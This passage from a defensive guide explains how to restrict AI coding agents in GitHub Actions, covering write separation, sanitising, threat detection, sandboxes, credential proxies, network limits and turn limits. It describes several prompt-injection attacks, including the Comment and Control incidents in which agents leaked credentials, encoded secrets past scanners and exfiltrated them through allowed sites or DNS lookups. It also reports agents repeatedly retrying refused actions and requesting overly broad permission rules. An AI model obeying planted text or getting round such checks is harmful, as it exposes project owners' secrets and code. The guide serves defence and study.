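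These refusals stop a hijacked fixer from adding a malicious package or planting instructions for the next agent. They also block some legitimate repairs, such as updating an outdated dependency that makes a test fail. The `fallback-to-issue` setting suits such cases because the writing job opens an issue with the proposed change and a warning, and a person decides whether to apply it.

The default list does not cover ordinary tests, so a fixer can make a failing test pass by deleting the check that fails, whether through poor judgement or because someone told it to. An owner can prevent this with `allowed-files`, which makes the writing job refuse changes to any file outside a given list, such as the files in the source folder. This works well if the tests are in their own folder, but the fixer then cannot repair a test that is wrong.

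Size limits catch some runaway changes. By default, a patch can touch at most 100 files. GitHub's documentation gives the default maximum size as 1,024 KB on one page and 4,096 KB on another, so an owner who relies on this limit should set it explicitly.

### Cleaning the text

Before the writing job publishes anything, it sanitises the text by removing or disabling parts that could do harm. It deletes hidden HTML comments and control characters, disables HTML tags, and replaces links with "(redacted)" unless they use HTTPS and lead to an approved site. GitHub's own sites are approved by default. Replacing the other links keeps a hijacked agent from posting a link to a phishing page, or one that carries stolen data in its address.

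The job also disables mentions of people who are neither collaborators nor participants in the discussion, so the agent cannot send notifications to strangers. By default, it leaves the first ten phrases that could trigger another bot and disables the rest. This prevents a flood of triggers, but a single phrase may be enough to start another agent. Owners who don't want agents to call each other can set `max-bot-mentions` to zero.

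Issues and comments are cleaned in a similar way before the agent reads them. This removes instructions that an attacker has hidden from human readers, but an instruction in plain English passes through because it has the same form as an ordinary bug report. Adding a site to `allowed-domains` lets the agent publish links to that site and also see links to it in strangers' text.

### The check that relies on a model

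The detection job uses a model to check whether the agent's output shows prompt injection, a leaked secret or a malicious patch. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, the model receives the workflow's prompt, the agent's requests and the patch, and returns true or false for each threat. By default, the job uses the same AI engine as the agent.

The detector can catch changes that fixed rules cannot, such as a login function that accepts one extra password. But it can be fooled in the same way as the agent, because it also reads text that an attacker may have written. An attacker who has fooled the agent may get it to produce output that also fools the detector, and using the same engine for both may make this easier. The detector also sees only the saved files, not the live repository, so it may miss a change that looks harmless until someone reads the code that calls it. Since it has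 no write access, the worst it can do is wrongly approve the output.

According to *Threat Detection*, a positive finding makes the workflow fail, and the writing job does not run. The detector also has a warning mode, in which a finding alone need not stop the run, so an owner should check which mode the compiled workflow uses. Anyone with admin or maintain access can also override the detector by replaying a blocked run's requests, which the writing job then applies as if the run had succeeded. This is useful after a false alarm, but the person should read the requests first.

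Owners can run conventional scanners, such as Semgrep for insecure code and TruffleHog for secrets, alongside the model or instead of it. The table shows what decides the result of each check and what it may miss.

| Check | What decides | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Types and numbers of writes | Fixed rule | One harmful write of a permitted type |
| Files and size of the patch | Fixed rule | A bad change to a permitted file |
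| Text cleaning | Fixed rule | A false statement in plain words |
| Search for secrets | Fixed patterns | A secret in an encoded or unfamiliar form |
| Threat detection | A model, by default | An attack that the model misjudges |
| Semgrep, TruffleHog | Fixed rules and patterns | Problems their rules do not describe |

GitHub's *Under the hood* lists filtering, moderation and secret removal as deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same result. This makes them easier to test. An owner can confirm with a single test that the job refuses a patch that edits `CLAUDE.md`, whereas a detector that catches one malicious patch may miss the next.

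### Previewing writes before allowing them

Setting `staged: true` lets a new workflow run for a while without changing anything. The agent does its full analysis, but the writing job only adds a list of the changes it would have made to the run's summary. GitHub calls this staged mode, which is confusing because staged writes normally do take effect. According to GitHub's *Staged Mode*, the preview includes each item's title, text and labels, and the changed lines for a pull request. The compiler also withholds write permissions from anything in preview, so an error in the preview code should not cause a real write.

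Owners can preview one type of write while allowing others. A cautious owner might let the fixer comment on failures from the first day but keep its pull requests in preview for two weeks. GitHub's *Safe Rollout* recommends moving from reports to previews, then to a safe trial of the real write path if previews are not enough, and only then to direct writes. Previews on ordinary failures will reveal bad repairs and noisy comments, but little about attacks unless somebody tries one.

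### Merging without a person

In late 2025, GitHub assured owners that Actions could not approve or merge pull requests, which guaranteed human involvement. That is no longer guaranteed, because GitHub Agentic Workflows now has an experimental write type that merges a pull request once it meets the owner's conditions, which can include particular labels. An owner who requires labels should make sure that the agent cannot add them itself.

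Another type, `approve-workflow-run`, lets an agent release a run that is waiting for approval. An agent that reads a stranger's pull request could then follow instructions planted in it and release the pull request's tests before anyone has looked at the code. Neither the reviewer nor the fixer needs either type.

### GitHub Copilot cloud agent

GitHub's coding agent, Copilot cloud agent, gives owners fewer choices. It runs in a sandbox on GitHub Actions when someone assigns it a task, on a schedule, or after certain events. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* describes the agent's access to the repository from the sandbox as read-only. The agent cannot access any other repository, according to Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections*.

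GitHub lets the agent push to only one branch. If someone mentions it on an existing pull request, it can push to that pull request's branch. Otherwise it gets a new branch whose name starts with `copilot/`. It cannot run `git push` itself and can only request a simple push. These limits are stricter than `contents: write`, which covers every unprotected branch. GitHub Agentic Workflows gets a similar result by giving that permission only to the job that applies the agent's changes.

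A person has to review and merge the agent's work. The agent cannot mark its draft pull request as ready, approve it or merge it, and the person who asked for the change cannot give the required approval. Without that last rule, one developer could use the agent to get around a policy that two people must see every change. On a project with a single maintainer, any required approval for a change the maintainer requested has to come from someone else.

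The agent also never receives comments from people without write access. This prevents much of the prompt injection that threatens an issue-sorting agent, but it would make Copilot a poor choice for that job on a public project. By default, Copilot also uses CodeQL to scan its code for known kinds of security flaw, checks for secrets and dangerous dependencies, and requests a separate Copilot review.

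Copilot's pushes do not start the repository's workflows until someone with write access clicks a button. Administrators can turn this requirement off, but GitHub warns that unreviewed code might then gain write access or reach the repository's secrets. An owner using an agent like the fixer would be tempted to turn it off, because each attempt to pass the tests would need another click.

Anthropic's action has a milder safeguard. When it answers a mention, it commits its changes to a new branch and posts a link, and the user has to open the pull request. Unlike Copilot's rules, this is only a default, which a workflow can change with a different prompt and more tools.

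### What is left to the reviewer

Separating the jobs stops a hijacked agent from acting directly on the repository. The agent can delete a branch, push to the main branch or edit a stranger's issue only if the owner has declared a write that does so. If the agent in Daelman's attack had only been able to request labels from a fixed list, it would have had no text field to put the credentials in. An agent that may post comments still has such a field. The search for secrets will not catch every secret, and it is even less likely to catch a confidential paragraph from a design document.

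For this separation to hold, GitHub assumes that the runner's operating system and containers are sound, as are the trusted components that connect the agent to the network and its tools. It also assumes that attackers cannot change the workflow. The system can detect when a compiled workflow no longer matches its source, but someone who controls the repository can change both. The defence therefore also relies on two ordinary repository controls, branch protection and mandatory review of workflow files.

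Most of all, this arrangement depends on someone reading the proposal. A patch that weakens a password check can satisfy every fixed rule if it is a single pull request, touches one permitted file, and contains no links or secrets. If the detector also misses it, only the reviewer can stop it. But the reviewer may not look closely at a draft pull request when the agent's last thirty repairs were fine, particularly if the tests pass.

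The review agent's output may get no later check. Its comment takes effect when a developer reads it, and the writing job cannot distinguish a false assurance that a change is safe from a true one. Owners should not count the agent's opinion toward the approvals that a merge requires, and should have a person read any change to code that handles logins, payments or secrets, whatever the agent wrote about it.

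## Restricting commands, files, secrets and network access

A read-only job token limits what the agent can change on GitHub, but not what it does on the runner. An agent with a shell runs commands as an ordinary user of that machine, so it can open any file that user can open and contact any address on the internet. It can also read environment variables, the named values a program receives when it starts, which often include the API key for the model. On GitHub's Linux runners, the user can normally act as administrator through `sudo`, so the agent can even read the memory of other programs. GitHub calls this a single trust domain because nothing separates the parts of a job from one another.

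An owner can restrict which tools the agent uses, which files its commands touch, which credentials it can reach and which sites it can contact. The reviewer can work without a shell, so limiting its tools is its main protection. The fixer has to run code, so it depends more on the other three restrictions.

### Tool allowlists

The software around the model checks each tool request against the allowlist before carrying it out. In Anthropic's action, an agent with a plain-text prompt has no shell and no access to GitHub's API until the workflow grants them through `--allowedTools` or a `permissions.allow` rule. Anthropic's sample for a daily report allows only two tools, one that lists commits and one that lists issues. A prompt can also call a skill, a packaged set of instructions that can grant further tools, so an auditor has to read the skill's file too.

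If the list of allowed tools is too short, a run can look successful but do nothing useful. In the sample reviewer, the action starts the server that posts inline comments only if `--allowedTools` names its tool. If an owner deletes that line as redundant, the job can still finish normally, but the review cannot post inline comments.

Refusals are easier to spot. Freitag's *Claude Code Permissions* shows the error Claude Code returns for a forbidden file, which includes the path and a notice that permission to read it "has been denied". Claude Code also tries to leave forbidden files out of directory listings, so the agent may instead report that a file does not exist.

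When an unattended agent requests a tool that isn't on its list of allowed tools, the software should refuse and return the refusal to the model as the tool's result. OCDevel, a third-party guide, recommends Claude Code's `dontAsk` mode for this. It warns against the flag that skips permission checks, which removes the approval prompt without replacing it.

The run continues after an action is refused, and the agent may find a permitted way to do the job, report that it could not finish, or keep trying. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) reports 34 runs in which restricted agents attempted an action that an attacker had planted. In 27 of them, the agent attempted it more than once. Repeated refusals in a log mean either that the list of permitted actions is too short for the task or that something is steering the agent, and either way they use up turns.

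#### Command patterns that grant too much

Allowing a program by name usually allows all of its options, and many ordinary programs can write files or start other programs. A check that looks only at the start of a line may miss a second command joined to the first. To avoid this, Bouras and colleagues split compound commands and check each part separately.

Commands that look harmless can also leak data. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* describes an August 2025 attack on Claude Code, which let several commands that look up internet addresses run without approval. An attacker could have the agent put stolen data in the name it looked up, and a server the attacker controlled would record it.

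Sometimes the software does not enforce the list of allowed commands. According to Miggo's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g*, a security advisory, earlier versions of Gemini CLI ignored detailed command lists in `--yolo` mode, which approves tool calls automatically. If an owner had allowed only `echo`, which prints text, the agent could still run any command. Owners should test the restriction by having the agent try a harmless command that is not on the list.

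Test commands are the hardest to restrict. Running pytest, a common tool for Python tests, executes the project's code, which the fixer can edit. A fixer that can edit files and run pytest can therefore run any program it can write. It needs a sandbox around everything the test command starts, because a narrower command pattern cannot prevent this.

Where a built-in tool can replace a shell command, as with searching files, the built-in tool is safer. Owners should remove the shell command instead of trusting the agent to choose well. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a test of 11 models on 544 scenarios, in which six of the models chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

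Even a short list of allowed tools with no shell can be dangerous. Microsoft's security researchers found a bot, on a fork of a large documentation project, that could search the repository, read its files and open a pull request. Someone had filed an issue disguised as a request for diagnostics, and the bot responded by proposing a page with hidden code that would have stolen visitors' login sessions, but only if the page was merged.

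### Sandboxed file access

A rule about file tools may not apply to shell commands. Anthropic describes the boundary around the working folder in Claude Code's manual mode as a permission prompt for the file tools. To confine shell commands as well, an owner needs a sandbox, which the operating system enforces on every program a command starts. On Linux, both Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can use bubblewrap, a program that gives a process its own restricted view of the machine.

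According to OCDevel, Claude Code's sandbox by default lets commands write only in the working folder but read nearly the whole computer, including the usual locations of cloud credentials and SSH keys. An owner has to exclude those folders with `denyRead`. A fresh GitHub runner holds fewer personal files than a developer's laptop, but an earlier step may have saved a login there, and a company's own long-lived runner may have accumulated many saved logins.

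GitHub Agentic Workflows restricts both. It runs the agent in a container, gives it read-only access to the runner's file system, and hides the contents of selected folders by covering them with empty ones. The agent can still use the compilers and other programs that earlier steps installed. GitHub chose this over building a complete set of tools inside the container, which would have duplicated existing setup steps and required more openings in the firewall.

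File restrictions often break tests, because test suites write caches, temporary files and build results in unexpected places. The log then shows messages such as "permission denied" or "read-only file system". A fixer may mistake such a message for the bug and change code that was fine. The owner can avoid this by running the test suite once in the sandbox without the agent and allowing writes only to the folders the suite needs.

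The sandbox may fail to start. If bubblewrap is missing, OpenAI's Codex falls back on a bundled helper, which works only if the system lets ordinary users create isolated environments. Some company runners forbid that. Claude Code's `failIfUnavailable` setting makes it stop with an error if the sandbox can't start. This is worth turning on in a pipeline, where nobody will be watching for a warning.

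### Credentials outside the agent's process

GitHub Agentic Workflows keeps the model's API key in a separate container so that the agent cannot reach or leak it. A proxy in that container receives the agent's model calls, adds the key and forwards the calls to the model. A second container, the gateway, starts the servers that provide the agent's extra tools and holds their credentials.

OpenAI's action also sends the key through a proxy, but the proxy runs on the same machine as the agent. An agent with `sudo` could read the proxy's memory, so the default setting, `drop-sudo`, removes administrator access before Codex starts. OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action* warns against relying on the alternative `read-only` setting to protect secrets. That setting stops Codex from changing files or using the network, but leaves it with elevated privileges. According to OpenAI's *codex-action*, Codex could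 still read the key if it can reach the proxy's memory.

Once `sudo` is removed, it stays unavailable until the job ends. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI in GitHub Actions*, therefore installs the project's dependencies before the agent's step and recommends moving later work that needs `sudo` to a separate job. If an owner leaves that work in the same job, the error appears in a later step that has no obvious connection to the agent.

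Tests that need a real password will also fail, usually with an error about a failed login or an empty variable. The fixer can often use a temporary database with a made-up password instead. Tests that need a real outside service are better left to the project's normal pipeline, which runs on the proposed repair after someone has approved it.

#### A gap between two tools

Anthropic's action can remove secrets from the environment of the commands that the agent starts, and it does so automatically in workflows that accept users without write access. Microsoft found that this protection covered shell commands but not the file-reading tool, which ran inside the agent's own process. That process's environment still contained the API key, and Linux presents a process's environment as a file, so the agent could read the key by opening that file.

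Microsoft's researchers confirmed this in a test workflow with the protection active. They planted text that presented the request as a compliance review and told the agent to alter the key before printing it. The model complied, and GitHub's scanner did not recognise the altered key as a secret. Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026. On 5 May, Anthropic released Claude Code 2.1.128, whose file-reading tool rejects the sensitive system files.

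A leading AI model had run automated probes from inside the runner for an hour and found nothing. The researchers found the flaw only after they gave the model the action's code and directed its search, so an owner's quick probing that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety. The fix also blocks only particular files and leaves the key in the process, so it protects less than GitHub's proxy does.

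#### Short-lived credentials

Owners can avoid storing an API key. Google's *Meet your new AI coding teammate* describes a federated login for business users that lets a workflow authenticate to Google Cloud without a stored key. Anthropic's action offers a similar option. A credential issued this way soon expires if stolen, whereas a stolen API key works until somebody revokes it.

Federation does not hide credentials from the agent, though. Anthropic's version needs the `id-token: write` permission, and RyotaK's planted issue exposed the credentials behind that permission. Federation is therefore best combined with isolation.

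### Outbound network access

A network allowlist lists the sites that the agent may contact, and a firewall or proxy blocks the rest. GitHub Agentic Workflows connects the agent's container to a private network whose only route to the internet is through the firewall. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands in Codex's `workspace-write` sandbox have no network access unless the owner turns it on.

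Blocking a few download programs is much weaker. A June 2026 version of Anthropic's security page listed a default block on `curl` and `wget`, the two most common. That stops a casual attempt, but an agent that can run Python can open a connection without either program.

Data can also leak through a permitted site. OCDevel notes that the proxy in Claude Code's sandbox does not inspect encrypted traffic, so it cannot tell pages on the same site apart. An owner who allows `github.com` so that the agent can fetch a library also lets it reach an attacker's repository. Address lookups need the same control as other traffic, since the August 2025 attack used only these lookups.

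When a firewall restricts an agent's network access, package installation is usually the first thing to fail. The agent's output shows a timeout, a failed address lookup or an installer that cannot find its registry. The firewall's log is more useful because it records the blocked destination. GitHub also records model calls at the proxy and tool calls at the gateway, so an investigator can match a blocked connection to the request that caused it.

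A sensible arrangement for the fixer is to install dependencies first and then run the agent with no network access except to the model. The agent then cannot repair a failure that needs a newer package, but GitHub's writing job would reject that change by default anyway.

### What the three actions do by default

The table compares Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's actions when the workflow's author sets no restrictions.

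| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell commands | None with a plain prompt | Permitted inside a sandbox | Depends on the optional `settings` input |
| Network | Whatever the allowed tools can reach | Off for sandboxed commands | Whatever the allowed tools can reach |
| Model's API key | In the agent's process; hidden from commands automatically only if the workflow accepts users without write access | Behind a proxy, with `sudo` removed | No separate proxy by default; federated login available |
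| What an auditor should check | Tools that a skill adds | Windows runners, which require the `unsafe` setting | Whether the settings actually load |

Anthropic's default suits the reviewer, which needs few tools. OpenAI's suits the fixer because it is designed for an agent that runs commands, and it confines those commands. Google leaves most of the restrictions to the workflow author, who would restrict the tools through the action's `settings` input. That input is optional, according to the action's input list as reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *google-github-actions/run-gemini-cli*.

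Google has made Gemini CLI stricter by default: when it runs unattended, it now ignores a folder's configuration files until the owner marks the folder as trusted. Miggo warns that older pipelines will fail to load their project settings until their owners update the pipelines. Trusting the folder restores those settings, but when the pipeline runs on an outsider's pull request, it also means trusting anything the outsider put in the folder. According to Google's *Gemini CLI configuration*, custom sandbox profiles are kept in the same project folder, so a pull request could include a changed definition of the sandbox meant to restrict it.

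OpenAI is replacing its sandbox setting with permission profiles, which allow more specific policies. A newer version of the action's guide, *codex action*, labels the profiles beta and says they require Codex 0.138.0 or later. If a workflow sets both a profile and the old sandbox option, the run fails before Codex starts. This failure is useful because it keeps the owner from mistaking the conflicting settings for a working restriction. OpenAI similarly restricts which sandboxes its own staff can use. A sample configuration in its *Running Codex safely* permits only `read-only` and `workspace-write`.

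### Comment and Control

In April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan published an attack that made three companies' agents leak their own credentials through GitHub. Guan called it Comment and Control, a play on "command and control", which refers to the servers attackers use to direct hacked machines. This attack needs no such server, because the attacker plants text in a pull request or issue and the agent returns the stolen credential in a comment, a log or a commit. The table draws on SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* and on a copy of Guan's post, ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026).

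| Product | Cause | Company's response | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | The pull request's title went straight into the prompt, and the agent had a shell and every environment variable | Rated the flaw critical, 9.4 out of 10, and paid $100 | Blocked one command and added warnings to the documentation |
| Google's Gemini CLI action | Strangers' issue text and comments went into the prompt of an agent that could reach its API key and post comments | Paid $1,337 | Added instructions to the system prompt |
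| GitHub's Copilot agent | Hidden text in an issue steered the agent, and the secret filter covered only the shell's own environment | Closed the report as a known issue, then reopened it and paid $500 | Named no specific fix, but was looking for ways to restrict access further |

Claude Code Security Review, a separate product from the general action that the reviewer uses, started Claude without a tool allowlist. Anthropic told Guan that the product "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", and blocked the command that lists running programs and their environments. Guan objected that another ordinary command reads the same data, and recommended allowing only the tools that a review needs. Guan did not try a full attack on the repaired version, but the objection is sound because a blocklist, unlike an allowlist, has to cover every route to the data.

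The Copilot attack is the most instructive because it got past three protections. GitHub removed secrets from the shell's environment, but the shell could inspect other processes on the same machine that still had them. GitHub scanned commits for secrets, but the agent had encoded the credentials in a form the scanner did not recognise. The firewall allowed traffic to GitHub, where the agent pushed its commit. The resulting file contained four credentials. A proxy in a separate container would have stopped the attack at the first step, since the agent would have had nothing to encode.

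These were demonstrations, not thefts from working projects. The attack on the Anthropic and Google products could start as soon as a stranger opened a pull request or an issue, if the workflow gave such runs access to secrets. The attack on Copilot also required someone to assign the issue to the agent without seeing the hidden text. Project owners had little chance to learn of the problem early. Guan had reported the Anthropic flaw in October 2025, and The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* criticises the companies for paying bounties and then keeping quiet.

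### Finding the smallest set of permissions that works

Workflow authors rarely limit permissions to the minimum needed. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows. It is hard to work out from the documentation which permissions an agent needs, because the agent chooses how to do the task. An owner can instead remove permissions and see whether the task still succeeds.

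*Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automates this to find suspicious instruction files, such as an AGENTS.md with instructions unrelated to the agent's work. In the paper's running example, a developer asks the agent to rename a function, and the instruction file contains an added order to upload an archive to an outside server. A model translates the order into three permissions: to read the archive, to run the transfer program and to connect to the server.

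Aletheia first runs the task in a sandbox with all the permissions. It then restores the project to its original state, removes one permission and runs the task again. The instruction file stays the same, so the agent still reads the order to upload but may find that it cannot. The same tests then judge both results. With C for the full configuration, C₋ₚ for the configuration without permission p, and A for the set of operations that a configuration allows, p is unnecessary for the task when

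- the result under C passes the tests,
- the result under C₋ₚ passes the same tests, and
- A(C₋ₚ) is strictly smaller than A(C).

The last condition matters because permissions overlap. If the agent may read a whole folder, it can still read a file in that folder after losing its permission for that file, so a passing test would not show that the agent can work without the file. The method needs n + 1 runs for n permissions, or four in the example.

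Shi and colleagues tested Aletheia on 314 malicious instruction files from an existing collection and 85 harmless ones, 80 of which came from real repositories. It flagged all 314 malicious files and three of the harmless ones. On the harmless files, a test took 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average.

The perfect score covers only a narrow set of conditions. Every test used the same model and the same small Python task, renaming one function, with at most eight turns per run. That task plainly doesn't require uploading files, but an agent fixing real code legitimately needs many more permissions. An attacker could ask for something that uses only those permissions, such as adding a subtle flaw to the file under repair, and Aletheia would find no excess permission. The experiment also didn't involve GitHub runners, job tokens or long test suites.

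#### Applying the method to the fixer

The published tool checks instruction files, but the same procedure can shorten a workflow's permission list. An owner could take several old test failures with known repairs, restore the repository to its state before each repair, and run the fixer first with the full list and then with one item removed. The tests used to judge the repairs should be stored where the fixer can't edit them.

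Suppose the fixer has eight permissions. One round takes nine runs, so three rounds on each of five old failures take 135 runs. At an assumed $1 per run, the total is $135. That seems reasonable for a workflow that will run every day but excessive for one that sorts a few issues a month.

Each test should be repeated because agents sometimes fail for unrelated reasons. If the fixer succeeds 80% of the time with everything allowed, one failure after removing a permission is weak evidence that the fixer needs it. If the runs are independent, three failures in a row would happen by chance only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), so the missing permission probably matters. One success shows that the agent can do the task without the permission, but the owner should also check whether it now takes many more turns.

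Finally, the owner has to test the shortened list as a whole. If the agent has two editing tools, each will look unnecessary because the agent can use the other, but removing both would leave it unable to edit anything.

### Separate permissions for each sub-agent

Even the smallest list for a whole task may be too broad for part of it. The fixer needs to run tests and edit code, but one agent doesn't have to do both. Bouras and colleagues built CapScope, which splits the work among sub-agents, each with its own list. One runs the tests, another edits the source and a third checks the result, while an orchestrator assigns the tasks.

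In CapScope, a model predicts what the task will need from only the user's request and the file names, before any agent reads the repository's contents. Ordinary code turns this prediction into a fixed upper limit on permissions. The orchestrator can give a sub-agent only permissions within that limit, and CapScope checks every tool request against the permissions of the sub-agent that made it. If the test runner follows instructions planted in a test's output and tries to change a signing key, the request fails because only the editing agent can write to the source.

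The experiment used five small Python repairs, with planted instructions in five places: the README, AGENTS.md, a skill file, a source comment and the test output. The researchers ran each combination of repair and location three times under each of four sets of rules, for a total of 300 runs. The planted actions looked like ordinary maintenance, and each left a marker if it was carried out.

| Permissions | Planted action carried out | Repair succeeded | Mean time |
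|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| One fixed blocklist | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One list per task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| One list per agent (CapScope) | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The blocklist covered familiar dangers such as password files and destructive commands, but it made almost no difference because it didn't include the planted actions. A list made for the task helped, but it had to include everything that any of the agents needed. CapScope's separate lists stopped nearly all of the remaining attacks without further reducing the number of repairs. The three attacks that CapScope failed to stop all involved AGENTS.md.

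The main drawback was longer run times. Some of the extra time came from agents repeatedly retrying refused actions, and five runs reached the 15-minute limit, which raised the average. The median was 208 seconds. Of CapScope's seven unsuccessful repairs, two failed because the prediction left out a permission the repair needed. In two more, the test runner worked out the right edit but could not make it, and the orchestrator never passed it to the agent that could. The last three had passing tests but ran out of time.

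Those two misrouted repairs suggest that dividing permissions also requires dividing the work well, and larger projects would probably make both harder. The experiment used one model, Qwen 3.5 Flash, on tiny projects and did not test a CI runner with real credentials. CapScope does not confine the programs that a permitted command starts. The test runner could not edit source files directly, but pytest still executes the project's code, so a real pipeline would also need a sandbox. CapScope also does not keep data confidential, because commands such as `grep` can read files outside the folders assigned to an agent.

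### Permission rules saved from interactive sessions

Developers often build up an allowlist by working with an agent on their own machine. When the agent asks to run a command, they can approve similar commands for the future, and the software saves a rule. According to Anthropic figures cited in *From Approval to Abuse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had set up at least one rule for shell commands by hand as of June 2026.

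Yang and colleagues studied whether hostile material in a repository can lead an agent to ask for a permission rule that is too broad. They tested Codex and Claude Code with two models each, on routine requests such as running a project. In 58 of 100 cases, the agent requested a rule broad enough to support a harmful goal the researchers had chosen. It never requested such a rule without the hostile material. The researchers then assumed that the user had approved the rule, and in 47 of the 58 cases the agent completed the harmful goal without triggering another prompt.

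The study did not measure how many people would approve such a rule, and it did not cover CI, where nobody is present to approve a new rule during an unattended run. A pipeline is at risk if someone copies a developer's saved rules into the workflow or commits them to the repository with the project's settings, because a rule accepted to get through one afternoon's work would then apply to every unattended run. Owners should write the pipeline's list from scratch, starting with no shell commands and adding one only when a run has failed without it.

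## Setting a turn limit

An allowlist limits which commands the fixer can run, but the fixer can still run a permitted command a hundred times. A turn limit ends the run after a fixed number of passes through the loop. A high limit lets a stuck fixer waste more money, while a limit that is too low may end the run just before a repair that would have worked.

### What counts as a turn

In Claude Code, a turn is one response from the model and all the tool calls in it, so a turn limit does not limit the number of actions. In Anthropic's four-turn example of fixing tests, the first three turns contain five tool calls.

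The fourth turn is the agent's closing message, and Anthropic advises leaving room for it. With a limit of three, the agent would fix the code, but the run would end with an error instead of the closing message. In March 2026, Anthropic's documentation still described the limit as counting only turns with tool calls, so a limit chosen under that rule may be one turn short.

TanStack's *maxIterations*, which documents part of a toolkit for web developers, similarly describes a limit that counts model turns and suggests a separate check for limiting tool calls.

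Elsewhere, a turn can cover much less or much more work. In the programming tournaments between agents in *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), a turn was one thought and one shell command. Each agent had 30 turns per round. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually took 23, while GPT-5 and o3 took about 15. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a turn was a whole programming requirement, for which an agent could run up to 120 commands. In OpenAI's hosted Agents API, a message sent while a turn is under way steers that turn, so one turn can include many model calls. A limit taken from one product or study therefore needs checking before anyone uses it in another.

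### Where to set it and what the run returns

In Anthropic's action, the limit is an option in the `claude_args` setting, such as `--max-turns 5` in Anthropic's example. According to Anthropic's command reference, the option works only in non-interactive runs and has no default value. According to Tessl, a third-party documentation site, agents built with OpenAI's Agents SDK stop after 10 passes by default. Ten passes are enough for many reviews but probably too few for a difficult repair.

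GitHub Agentic Workflows has a `max-turns` setting for Claude. For Copilot, GitHub lists `max-continuations` instead. This setting controls how many runs follow one another but does little to limit the number of model calls in each. Both settings go in the block at the top of the workflow's Markdown file, so a change takes effect only after the owner recompiles the workflow.

When Claude Code reaches the limit, it returns an `error_max_turns` result, which has no final answer but includes the number of turns, the cost so far and a session ID. The process also exits with an error code, which normally makes the job fail. OpenAI's SDK raises a `MaxTurnsExceeded` error. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a developer describes losing the last tool result when this error occurred, and getting the same error after retrying. An owner who uses that SDK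 should save each tool result as it arrives.

Stopping the loop does not undo what the agent has already done. If the review agent posts comments as it goes, it may have commented on three files and never opened the fourth, and a developer could mistake the lack of comments on the fourth for approval. A later step in the workflow should therefore run a fixed script that marks the review as incomplete, since the agent has no turns left to write the message.

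The fixer's edits disappear with the runner unless a later step saves them. A useful first step is to rerun the tests on the edited code in the same sandbox. If the tests pass, the agent may have had only its closing message left to write, and the patch can go through the usual checks. If they fail, the workflow should save the patch and the log for a person to review and not open a pull request.

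Someone can continue a stopped run by passing its session ID to `--resume`, which restores everything the agent had read and done. On a temporary runner, this works only within the same job or if the workflow has saved the session's transcript. The transcript can contain anything the agent read, so it needs the same protection as the log.

### Why long runs cost so much

A language model keeps no memory between calls. On every turn, the software sends it the whole conversation again, including the instructions, the earlier tool calls and their results. Suppose the conversation starts with *s* tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure and bill text) and each turn adds *d* more. The model then reads *s* tokens on the first turn, *s* + *d* on the second, and *s* + (*n* − 1)*d* on turn *n*. Adding these up gives the total input for *n* turns:

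n·s + d·n(n − 1)/2

The second term grows with the square of the number of turns. With a starting context of 5,000 tokens and 1,000 more per turn, a 20-turn run uses 100,000 + 190,000 = 290,000 input tokens. A 40-turn run uses 200,000 + 780,000 = 980,000, and an 80-turn run uses 400,000 + 3,160,000 = 3,560,000, about twelve times as many as the 20-turn run.

Caching lowers the price of this rereading. Providers can store the part of the conversation that a model has already processed and charge less when the next call begins with the same text. Over *n* turns, only *s* + (*n* − 1)*d* tokens are new, and the rest can come from the cache. The table assumes $3 per million new input tokens and $0.30 per million cached ones.

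| Turns | Total input tokens | New tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with ideal caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 290,000 | 24,000 | $0.87 | $0.15 |
| 40 | 980,000 | 44,000 | $2.94 | $0.41 |
| 80 | 3,560,000 | 84,000 | $10.68 | $1.29 |

These figures leave out the model's output and any charge for writing to the cache. Real runs also don't add the same amount each turn, and Claude Code summarizes older parts of a conversation when it nears the model's maximum length, which slows the growth. The example still shows how much caching matters, because halving an 80-turn run saves $7.74 without caching and only $0.88 with it.

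*TurnCost* (Kumar and Pandey, 2026) calculated costs this way for 600 published runs, which used two open-weight models and two agent programs. On average, 98.6% of the input tokens could come from the cache, so an estimate at the full input price was about 7.1 times the cost with caching. That figure assumes nearly perfect caching. The ratio falls to 4 if caching works only 90% as well, and to 1.45 if it works only 50% as well.

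The number of turns alone accounted for 84% of the variation in the logarithm of cost between runs, while average tool output size accounted for 4%. Cost rose roughly as the number of turns to the power 1.23, so doubling the turns multiplied the cost by about 2.3. The longest tenth of runs had a median of 168 turns and cost seven times as much as the shortest tenth, even though their tool outputs were smaller.

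Part of this relationship is true by definition, because a run's cost is the sum of its turns' costs. It also doesn't show that an agent could do the same work in fewer turns. And the collection left out runs that reached their turn limit, which matter most to an owner setting one. But for an owner choosing between fewer turns and shorter tool outputs, Kumar and Pandey's figures suggest looking at turns first, because even the most aggressive shortening of outputs saved only 11% to 19%.

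### What a limit costs in solved tasks

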